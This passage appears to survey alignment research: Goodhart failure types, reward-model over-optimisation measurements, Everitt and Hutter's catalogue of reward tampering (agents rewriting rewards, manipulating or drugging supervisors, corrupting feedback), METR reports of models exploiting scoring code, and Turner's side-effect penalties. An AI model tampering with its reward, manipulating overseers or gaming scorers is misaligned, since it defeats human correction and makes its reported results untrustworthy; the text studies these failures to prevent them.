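The adversarial kind changed most. Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who pursue their own goals from agents who respond to the regulator's incentives. They call the second case a *cobra effect*, after a story from colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The cleaning robot does much the same with dust. If its designers think of it as a separate agent responding to an incentive, its behaviour is also a cobra effect, a third possible label for the same case.

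An agent with its own goals can do harm without changing the metric. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by ability plus polish, because it cannot tell the two apart. A recruiter who wants to place his friends draws up a shortlist of polished friends and unpolished strangers. The list does not favour his friends as a group, but when the employer picks the highest scorers, the unpolished strangers drop out and the friends get the jobs. The paper includes a small mathematical model with this structure, in which the agent's goal and the agent's own metric are uncorrelated until the regulator selects.

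The critical LessWrong post also called the adversarial category too broad. Its writer suggested separating, for instance, a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place from one that merely pushes the agent the wrong way at some point. In one example, an agent learning to navigate a room kept walking out of bounds because this ended the episode, and a quick end with no reward was better than a long run of penalties. Manheim replied that the paper had already called this category less clear than the others. He had since argued that all failures involving several agents reduce to single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

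The paper contains little about AI in particular. Manheim entered it in round 2 of the prize, together with a post of his own, but neither won. He told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that the two were separate because he wanted the paper to be useful outside AI, and because agreement with Garrabrant on the AI-specific points had "proved difficult".

Manheim did not list his disagreements with Garrabrant, but *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) rejects Garrabrant's view that causal errors were easy to avoid in the settings where AI then operated. Manheim quotes the advice to work out the causal structure with statistics before acting, and replies that people cannot do this well. He argues that even randomised trials are not enough unless they test every combination of factors. He thought causal errors were harder to avoid than regressional and extremal ones, where caution and outside checks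 help.

He expected causal mistakes to appear only after deployment, since a test environment is usually simple and well specified. He also doubted that penalties for side effects would prevent these mistakes, because an AI would predict its side effects with the same mistaken model. One of his examples is China's campaign to kill birds that ate crops, even though the birds also ate other pests.

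One commenter replied that a good decision-maker would know about this risk and act carefully when it was high. The commenter also challenged Manheim's claim that finding causes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Manheim answered that computational complexity was not his field and that he might be wrong. His practical point does not depend on the claim, since a lack of data, and not only a lack of computing power, can keep an AI from noticing that its causal model is wrong.

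### Measurements on reward models

When Garrabrant wrote his post, nobody had carefully measured how fast a learned proxy fails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did so at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

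They used two methods. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the rate at which further optimisation erodes it. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Generating more would raise the proxy score but make the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with up to 60,000.

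Larger proxy models and more data both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

They attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. With normal noise, as in the table above, the gold score should never fall as the proxy score rises, but it did. They concluded that either the noise was not normally distributed or another of the four kinds was involved.

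Garrabrant's definitions rule out two of the four types of failure for best-of-n. The method only chooses between answers the model has already written, which is his remedy for causal Goodhart, and adversarial Goodhart doesn't apply because no agent in the experiment was trying to game the proxy. The remaining explanations are heavy-tailed noise and an extremal failure. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found make the extremal explanation more likely, although other reward models might have different tails.

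Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly to match people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they have the same problem. The researchers used GPT-4's judgments as their gold standard and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline. The failure again looks mainly extremal, because the models extended a pattern from the training data too far. Any padding that raised scores without improving the answers would also be causal.

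Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired the answers to get up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

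In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the true values of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so training can at best find the highest of 2M draws. That value grows very slowly with M. If every answer is relevant to the prompt and the standard deviation is 1, the upper limit on the gain is about 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, an increase of less than 40% for a thousand times as much data. They advise developers to increase K in step with log M, because a smaller K gives up possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimising.

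This is mostly a regressional result. The theory includes selection and noisy comparisons but no point at which the answers start to behave differently, so it explains why gains level off better than why they reverse. In both this study and the 2022 one, the gold standard was itself a reward model, so the numbers measure how well a small model imitates a larger one. The gap between either model and real people could be wider.

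### *Robustness to Scale* and the other winning posts

Over-optimisation is one way a working method can fail when the system becomes more capable. Garrabrant wrote about this general problem in *Robustness to Scale*, one of his four winning posts from round 2. He wanted alignment proposals to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when a system's abilities change, and he distinguished three requirements.

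*Robustness to scaling up* means that a design does not depend on the AI being weak. Designers can check this by imagining that the AI achieves the maximum of whatever it is optimising. For example, if they restrict an AI so that the easiest way to do its task has a side effect they like, a more capable version may find a way around the restrictions.

*Robustness to scaling down* means that a design does not depend on the AI being strong. For example, an AI might be designed to act only in ways it predicts humans would approve. If its predictions are slightly wrong and it builds many of them on one another, the errors can multiply until it pursues what looks like a random goal.

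*Robustness to relative scale* means a design does not depend on its parts being equally strong. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, the first may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses if it improves faster.

Garrabrant worried about proposals that lacked these properties because he thought AI was early in a steep rise in ability. He admitted that people might have to build systems that were not robust and be careful not to push them too far.

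One reader objected that scaling down is no great concern if people can test whether a component is good enough before they rely on it. The reader also thought relative scale was often manageable, since a model changes very little between training steps and the previous version should be able to check the new one. The reply was that the two sides of a contest may need different skills. A model's ability to suggest plans could improve faster than its ability to check them, even if each step is small. The reader agreed that these unequal contests were the interesting case.

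Another commenter feared that the post would lead people to abandon promising but flawed ideas that others might have fixed. A third doubted that anything is robust at every scale, because properties of complex systems usually hold only over a limited range. At least one sceptic of robustness to scaling down, a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, later changed his mind. He wrote in *Robustness to Scaling Down More Important Than I Thought* (2022) that he had long failed to see the value of that requirement.

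The other three posts were shorter and on separate subjects. *Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI* is about where people get their expectations of advanced AI. *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* criticises forecasts of when such AI will arrive that assume no other disaster happens first. *Knowledge is Freedom* defines knowing a fact as being able to make one's choices depend on it. Readers ranked the four posts in the opposite order to Garrabrant, who wondered whether this was because important ideas took more background to appreciate. One reader voted for every post except *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, which he said gave advice he had not been persuaded to follow.

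## When the reward signal itself is wrong: Everitt and Hutter's paper

A reinforcement learner has no direct access to what its designers want. It receives numerical rewards, which can be wrong. In OpenAI's over-optimisation experiments, the reward model made mistakes, but the language model had no way to alter it. A more capable agent might be able to change the program that computes its reward, or mislead the person who supplies it.

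Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the second round with a long paper about such failures. Hutter was known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent reinforcement learner. *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), their April 2018 draft, set out to categorise the sources of misalignment in these agents and collect remedies. They retitled the 22 June revision *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018).

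### The agent and its reward channel

Everitt and Hutter's agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it bases each decision on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards (numbers between 0 and 1). Many simple models of reinforcement learning instead assume that the current observation contains all the information an agent needs.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it gives a weight to each one it considers possible. The probability it assigns to a history *h* is a weighted mixture:

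ξ(h) = Σ ξ(ν) × ν(h)

The sum is over the possible environments ν. The agent gives each environment ν a weight ξ(ν), and ν(h) is the probability of the history h in that environment.

Suppose a lever pays out 90% of the time in one environment and 30% of the time in another, and the agent gives the two environments equal weight. It expects a payout with probability 0.6. If it pulls the lever and gets a payout, its weight for the first environment rises to 0.75, and its probability of a payout on the next pull also rises to 0.75.

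Theories of reinforcement learning usually place the agent outside its environment, where its actions cannot affect its own workings. Everitt and Hutter dropped this assumption and drew causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it influences. The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, but its actions may also affect its sensors, its reward function or the reward itself. For each part of the graph, Everitt and Hutter asked whether it could be wrong from the start and whether the agent could change it.

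Everitt and Hutter measured misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the human's, given how the agent actually behaves. They proved that an agent's value to the human is at least its success by its own standard minus its misalignment. Because this is only a lower limit, a misaligned agent can still be useful if it is too weak to push its flawed goal very far. They thought most AI systems of the time were like this.

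### Where misalignment can enter

In the simplest arrangement, designers write a reward function in advance and never correct it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that looks after a computer system and earns reward for keeping it fast and secure. The program finds a variable in memory that always matches its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it.

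A person could instead give the rewards directly, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This removes the risk of a faulty reward program, but it gives the agent a reason to influence the person. In another of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than full reward. They concluded that having a person give the rewards directly creates more problems than it solves.

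They preferred to combine the two. A *reward predictor* learns from data that people provide while the agent is running, such as demonstrations or comparisons between outcomes, and computes the reward from what it has learned. People can then correct a mistaken reward, but the agent may be able to corrupt the data. For example, a city's AI that learns from residents' feedback on a website might discover that it can submit feedback too, and approve of everything it does.

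The main sources of misalignment across the three arrangements are listed below, with an example of each from the paper.

| Source | Example | Seen in an AI system by 2018? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the reward signal | A robot bangs its head on a wall to press its reward button | No |
| The agent changes the reward function | An agent designs its own software update, with a function that always gives the maximum | No |
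| The reward function is wrong from the start | A boat-racing agent circles a lagoon to hit the same targets and never wins | Yes |
| The agent alters its own observations | A surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras | No |
| Unaltered observations mislead | A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt points its sensors at clean places | No |
| The agent influences the person | An agent gives its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything | No |
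| The person misjudges what they see | A robot places its hand so that it appears to hold an object | Yes |
| The agent corrupts the training data | The city's AI submits its own feedback | No |
| Unaltered training data mislead | A robot asks a leading question and gets the answer it can most easily act on | No |
| The reward predictor is inadequate | A predictor has too few parameters to represent what people want | No |

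### The impossibility result of 2017

Everitt and Hutter had already studied wrong rewards with three DeepMind researchers in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). They gave each state a true reward and a *corruption function*, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. They called the difference between the two rewards reward corruption, whether it came from a faulty sensor, a badly written reward function or deliberate interference by the agent.

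Take four states, one of which is corrupt. The last column is needed for the proof.

| State | True reward | Observed reward | True reward in a mirror-image world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximises observed reward tries every state, moves to D and stays there. It observes a reward of 1.0 at each step, but the true reward is 0.1. In C the true reward would have been 0.8, so its regret is 0.7 per step.

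The agent cannot avoid this kind of loss if it knows nothing about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues proved that when every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They proved this by pairing each world with another in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to keep the observed rewards the same.

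The agent observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it stays in C, it loses nothing in the original world and 0.7 per step in the mirror world, where D is the best state. In the same order, the losses are 0.7 and 0 for D, 0.3 and 0.4 for B, and 0.6 and 0.1 for A. The two losses always add up to 0.7, so whatever the agent does, it loses at least 0.35 per step in one of the worlds.

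The theorem assumes that any corruption is possible. Under an assumption this broad, observed rewards carry no information about true ones, and Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising. They therefore made the problem easier by assuming that the designers could guarantee that some states were safe, and that at most *q* of the others were corrupt. They also assumed that the agent could reach every state and stay there, and that many states had high true rewards.

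Even so, they constructed cases in which the average regret was 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states without a guarantee. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Both agents that maximise observed reward and agents that treat it only as evidence about the true reward had this much regret.

The four states show why the second kind of agent fails too. Suppose it knows that at most one state is corrupt. That state could be A, B, C or D, or there could be none. In four of these five cases, the reward in D really is 1.0, so the agent goes there as well unless it has a particular reason to distrust D.

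### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence to contradict a corrupt reading. *Decoupled data* is information about a state's reward that the agent can receive in a different state. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

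Suppose the agent can ask in every state what D is worth. In A, B and C it hears 0.1, and in D it hears 1.0. If at most one state is corrupt, at most one of these four reports can be wrong. So D must be worth 0.1, and the agent moves to C.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for each state, it can get a report from a safe state or reports from more than 2*q* states. At most *q* of those reports can be wrong, so the true value always has a majority. The agent therefore needs three reports if one state may be corrupt, and five if two may be. If it could ask about D only in A and D, it would have one report of 0.1 and one of 1.0, so neither value would have a majority. It might still find D's true reward by comparing reports about the other states, working out that D is corrupt and ignoring the reports it gets there. Everitt and colleagues noted that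 a weaker condition of this kind can be enough.

Their proof also gives an upper limit on the average time the learning takes. It assumes that the agent wanders at random until it has received every available report. With four states and four actions, each leading directly to one of the states, the limit is 4,096 steps. If the most distant states were ten steps apart instead of one, it would be almost three quadrillion. An agent that explored more sensibly could be much faster, but the proof does not show that learning is practical in a large world.

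Everitt and colleagues compared several sources of such data. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), an agent watches what a person does and infers what the person wants. This mostly tells the agent about states the person could soon reach, so it may get too few reports on distant states. They constructed a two-state example in which the agent settled permanently on the wrong state. Stories seemed more promising because a novel or a news report can describe almost any situation and the agent can read it almost anywhere. Careful evaluations by a supervisor in a safe laboratory also seemed more promising. For agents without such data, they proposed quantilizers.

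All this assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it gets the report. That makes sense for a sensor that fails in the shower, but not for a mistake that people make everywhere. If human raters think padded answers are better, they will think so wherever the agent is, and all four reports on D will be 1.0. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

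### The other remedies

Decoupled data does not stop an agent from overwriting its reward. The reward predictor can learn that overwriting is bad and assign it a very low reward, but the number the agent writes replaces the predictor's. Everitt and Hutter therefore based their designs on another remedy, *simulation optimisation*.

An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive. A simulation optimiser predicts what it will do and observe under a plan, then scores that prediction with its current reward function. The program that looks after the computer system would still predict that overwriting the variable leads to huge rewards, but those rewards would not count, and its current function would give an encrypted, unusable system a low score.

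This removes the incentive to change the reward or the reward function. It does not help against false observations, since the agent's current function may also score those highly. The agent also needs an explicit model of the world to make its predictions. Many practical systems are *model-free* and learn only how much reward to expect from each action, and Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to give them this protection.

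A second choice is whether the agent should consider that changing its goals would change its later actions. If it does, it will defend its goals against hackers and accidents. Otherwise, it will let its designers correct its reward function, but it will not defend itself against anyone else, and it may build helpers that keep the old goals after the correction.

To deal with false observations, Everitt and Hutter relied on people to keep correcting the reward predictor. If the agent fakes a view of a clean room, someone can report that the room is dirty. But this gives the agent a reason to corrupt the reports, and it may accept low rewards for a while if enough false data will eventually make the predictor generous. They described four ways to remove this incentive:

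- The agent can score its plans using only the data it already has, so it gains nothing by corrupting later data. However, it might go ahead with a theft that it knows people would object to, because the reward predictor has not yet learned this.
- The agent and the reward predictor can be a single Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner cannot expect new evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it already knows, so it cannot plan to persuade itself. The calculations are often too large to carry out.
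- The agent can reject any plan that is expected to shift the predictor's beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose the predictor is 50% sure that people want paperclips. An honest question might raise this to 90% or lower it to 10% with equal chance, for an average of 50%, so the agent may ask it. A leading question that is certain to raise it to 90% fails the test.
- The agent can score its plans using the data it would have received under some fixed default policy. Its real actions do not affect these imaginary data, but it also cannot ask for the information it needs.

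Each of these also needs decoupled data. An agent with no incentive to corrupt its data can still receive corrupt data by accident, learn the wrong reward from it, and keep returning to the situation that produced the corrupt data.

### A reader's objections and the June revision

Some commenters on the award announcement discussed whether a paper already under way should have won, but one reader posted detailed notes on the paper itself. Everitt thanked him and said that he was moving to another continent and would update the draft within a few weeks.

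The June revision deals with several of the reader's notes. He had found the description of the agent's weights odd and spotted a wrong abbreviation in a footnote. The revision has neither problem. He had also pointed out that a human and an AI could agree on the best policy and still count as misaligned, only because the utilities of one were more spread out. The revision fixes this by scaling both utility functions to have the same mean and spread.

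His other complaint still applies. The definition compares the two utility functions under the policy the agent follows, whereas he wanted to compare the policies each function would lead to. An AI and a human might agree about everything that happens under the current policy but disagree completely about what would be better.

He was also unconvinced by the argument that an agent would not build itself new sensors and limbs to escape its reward function. Everitt and Hutter had argued that the agent searches only for plans that use its original actions and observations. The reader replied that it could use its original actions to build the new equipment, then send itself observations that earn a high reward and contain the facts it needs. The revision describes this safeguard as partial and leaves open how to build it into a real system.

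The default policy troubled him too. If the default is to do nothing, the agent will imagine a world in which confused programmers are trying to repair it, and will learn from what they would say there. The revision suggests a random policy or one that seeks information. Either would avoid this case, though the data might still be about the wrong things.

His most important objection was that decoupled data doesn't determine how an agent generalises to new situations. An agent can learn everything people want in normal states of the world, hear stories about other states, and still be wrong about states that nobody mentioned.

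He was right about this, because the 2017 theorem assumes a finite number of states and a report on every one. Suppose we add a fifth state, E, that no report mentions. The reports from A, B, C and D about one another can all agree without giving the agent any information about E. The agent has to guess from how E resembles the other states, and majority voting cannot determine which resemblances matter. More stories would cover more states, but the agent would still have to interpret the stories. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent reads in books that happiness is good but cannot tell a real smile from a fake one, so it persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on his face.

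For a similar reason, the reader hesitated to call any of the paper's designs aligned. An agent might misjudge people's values and faithfully pursue the wrong ones. In the abstract of the April draft, Everitt and Hutter had claimed "a number of aligned AI designs". The June abstract has the more cautious "high-level blueprints" instead, and they did not explain the change.

Everitt and Hutter evidently meant to say more about the limits of decoupled data. One sentence in that section of the revision begins "There are still ways in which decoupled data can fail to" and breaks off. Further on, the same passage appears many times. At the end of the section, they leave it to future work to establish what data an agent would need.

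### Later work on reward tampering

They never finished that version. A note on the revision refers readers to its 2019 replacement, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, 2021), later published in the journal *Synthese*. In a LessWrong comment, Everitt described the replacement as the culmination of several years of work, including his thesis and the prize-winning paper. He had wanted to find out whether reinforcement learning could be made safe or whether people would need a different framework.

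The new paper uses *causal influence diagrams*, which also mark the agent's decisions and goals. Everitt thought one of the most useful insights from them was that every problem corresponds to an unwanted path in the diagram, and almost every solution removes that path. He distinguished between tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with the observations that go into it. He matched the first to what Abram Demski, a winner in round 4, called the easy wireheading problem, and the second to the hard one. *Wireheading* is an older term for an agent taking control of its own reward. It comes from experiments in which rats had electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

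A reader of some related diagrams objected that the results can depend on how one divides an AI into boxes. Everitt agreed that the division was a choice, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several versions. The method can therefore miss a problem if the part the agent tampers with is hidden inside a larger box.

Other researchers studied the learning process. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* contrasts Everitt and Hutter's model with one in which the full history of actions and observations determines which reward function is correct. An agent that acts while it is still learning can influence that history, for instance by manipulating the person who gives it feedback.

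Hutter returned to the subject in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), which reviewed the arguments that a generally intelligent reinforcement learner such as AIXI would seek unlimited power, including power over people, to control its own reward. The encrypted computer system is a small example, because once the program has raised its reward, anyone who could lower it again is a threat.

### Models that exploit their scorers

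Only two of the ten failures in the table had happened to an AI system when Everitt and Hutter wrote their paper, and both involved a flaw that the agent found rather than one it created. More evidence has since come from language models. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that recent models had sometimes raised their scores by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the task. When METR asked one of these models, OpenAI's o3, whether the user had intended this, it answered no.

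That answer resembles the theft example, in which the agent has correct information about what people want but its reward does not yet reflect it. It also means that better data about human wishes is of limited help, because a model may describe those wishes correctly and still do whatever its training rewarded.

The paper's theory does not apply directly to these models because it describes an ideal agent that calculates which policy will bring it the most reward. Everitt and Hutter warned against inferring too much from it about neural networks. A trained model may have learned habits that earned reward in training without pursuing reward itself. When a commenter raised this point about one of his later papers, Everitt agreed that he should probably weaken his claim that a trained agent behaves as if it were optimising the reward it was trained on. Evidence that models exploit their scorers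 therefore confirms that the failures are real, but doesn't show that they happen for the reason the theory gives.

These failures also affect attempts to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust.

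Suppose a model completes 40% of eight-hour tasks honestly and gets a passing score on another 20% by cheating. Its time horizon is longer than eight hours if cheating counts as success, because it then passes 60% of these tasks, and shorter if cheating counts as failure. Before choosing either rule, the testers have to know which attempts were dishonest. They can't learn this from the score, so they need other evidence, such as a record of what the model did or a second test without the same flaw.

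## Penalising side effects: Turner's two winning entries

Everitt and Hutter studied rewards that are wrong, but a reward can also be right about the task and leave out everything else the designers care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer and the reward doesn't penalise breaking it.

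The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but then they would also need penalties for harming the carpet, the cat and everything else in the room. Alexander Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, wanted a general penalty for side effects that designers could add to any reward. Researchers call such a penalty an *impact measure*. Turner proposed two in 2018, and both won prizes.

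### Whitelisting

Turner, who posted on LessWrong as TurnTrout, presented the first measure in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). Since nobody can list every bad effect, he suggested listing a few acceptable effects and penalising all others.

The agent divides what it observes into objects and keeps a probability for what each object is. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards. After a collision, it is 10% sure of the vase and 90% sure of the shards. A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the robot is penalised in proportion unless that change is on the list. Each change on the list is allowed in one direction only, so designers can let a robot turn shards into a vase without allowing the reverse. They can also build the list from examples, such as videos of acceptable changes. Turner argued that gaps in the list would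 make the agent miss some opportunities but would not make it unsafe.

He tested the idea in 100 randomly generated gridworlds (small rooms made of squares) with a simulated, imperfect sensor for recognising objects. An ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases on its way to the goal. The whitelisting agent broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise, though it failed to finish a few rooms when the noise was high.

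These rooms were easy because the objects were already defined in the program. Turner described several ways in which the method could fail elsewhere. Wiping a hard drive with a magnet leaves the drive looking the same, so the robot would receive no penalty. The robot might mistake a very slow change for sensor noise. A robot forbidden to break up a floor might start to represent the floor as many separate tiles, and then not count removing them as damage.

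### Clinginess and its price

Turner worried most about a failure called *clinginess*. A clingy agent avoids changing things itself and also prevents other agents from changing them. If the robot expects a child to break the vase, which is a change not on the list, it can avoid the penalty by stopping the child. The easiest way to prevent every unlisted change might be to put objects, or people, into some kind of protected stasis.

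In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, Abram Demski called this the most damning failure. He thought a safeguard should at least do no harm when added to an already aligned AI, and that a clingy one would make such an AI try to reduce everyone's impact on the universe. Turner wrote in the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's closing announcement that this criticism had prompted his second post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018).

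The obvious remedy, penalising only what would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, also penalises the agent for how people respond to what it does. Turner first dealt with this by imagining a different comparison, in which the agent does nothing yet people act as if they had seen it carry out its plan. Their reactions are then the same in both cases and cancel out.

For plans with many steps, he compared stopping just after each step with stopping just before it. The agent is penalised for an effect if it would happen when stopping after the step but not before, and it also happens under the full plan. Suppose a robot pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. The vase would break if the robot stopped just after the push, but not if it stopped just before. Under the full plan the vase never breaks, so there is no penalty.

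A commenter objected that an agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt and escape the penalty when the belt later broke it, because the comparison would by then also have the vase on the belt. Turner replied that both simulations continue into the future, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase exactly once. He had noticed only after the prize deadline that he had not explained this, and had not felt comfortable editing the post then.

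The remedy lets an agent avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the side effects for it. An agent penalised for what people do has a reason to restrain them, but exempting it from that penalty gives it a reason to use them. Turner knew of no way, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, to distinguish a robot that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action merely happens to be followed by someone's decision to break it. He came away more pessimistic about finding a simple solution. Mowshowitz and Slepnev were especially happy with the discussion the two posts generated.

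### Attainable utility preservation

Three months later, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner concluded that the trouble came from thinking about effects on the world. He instead defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, making one paperclip has little impact, because the agent can still do almost anything else with its remaining energy, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact. Gaining power also counts as impact, because it makes most goals easier to achieve.

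He called the method *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). Three days before the round 4 deadline, he posted a shorter account, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2018), with a simpler formula and new experiments. This post won a joint first prize.

The designers choose a set of test goals. The agent does not pursue them, but at each step it estimates how well it could. Its score for action *a* in situation *s* is

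R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Scale(s)

R is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for test goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The sum covers all the test goals. λ sets how much the penalty matters, and dividing by Scale(s) keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the test rewards.

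Suppose the robot with the box has two test goals, reaching its charger and keeping flowers on display. Breaking the vase makes the second goal much harder, while walking round it takes the robot slightly further from its charger. With the scale and weight both set to 1, the scores are as follows.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Change in charger value | Change in flower value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
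| Break the vase | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walk round it | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.88 |

The robot walks round, as it would at any weight between about 0.21 and 45. Above 45, the penalty for walking round would exceed the reward, and the robot would stay where it was. Turner proposed finding a weight between such extremes by starting with a very small allowance of impact, roughly enough to make a paperclip, and increasing it until the agent does something useful.

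In this example, the designers chose a goal that involved a vase. More surprisingly, Turner claimed that random goals would also work. A broken vase interferes with every goal that needs a vase, and spilled paint with every goal that needs a clean floor. If most goals depend on the same things, an agent that stays able to pursue a random few probably also stays able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

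### The gridworld experiments

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested AUP in five gridworlds. In each, the agent could earn a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused a particular side effect. The agent did not observe this deduction.

- The crate: the agent should reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out.
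- The person: it should reach the goal without bumping into someone who is pacing back and forth.
- The off-switch: it should leave its off-switch alone, even though it then shuts down after two steps and cannot reach the goal.
- The vase: it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
- The pallet: it should reach the goal without stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

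The main alternative to AUP was *relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Turner and colleagues changed AUP one piece at a time to see which parts mattered. By default, they used 30 random test goals and a penalty weight of 0.67.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
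|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
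| AUP, penalising losses of ability only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used AUP's comparison with doing nothing and penalised gains as well as losses. The results therefore support these two choices more than attainable utility itself. Another limitation is that the planning agents had perfect models of their tiny worlds, which no real robot has.

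The evidence for random goals is stronger. In the crate world, five were enough to protect the crate. If goals were largely unrelated, the researchers would have needed an enormous number before one happened to protect it.

The experiments also showed that the agent never finished its task when the penalty weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any test goal. The scaled penalty was then exactly λ, and the agent's score for finishing was 1 − λ. This score was 0.33 at the default weight and negative at any weight above 1.

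Turner had corrected one result from the December version. In an earlier form of the pallet test, the agent was supposed to reach its goal without stopping a person from eating sushi, but at one setting it was clingy and stopped them. In *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, he wrote that he suspected the cause was how the agent had learned its values, and he later confirmed this.

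### SafeLife

A gridworld like these has a few dozen states, so an agent can keep a table of values for all of them. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They thought AUP and relative reachability needed more research before use in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. The levels have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread.

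In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and measured side effects by how much the agents disturbed green cells, which did not affect the reward.

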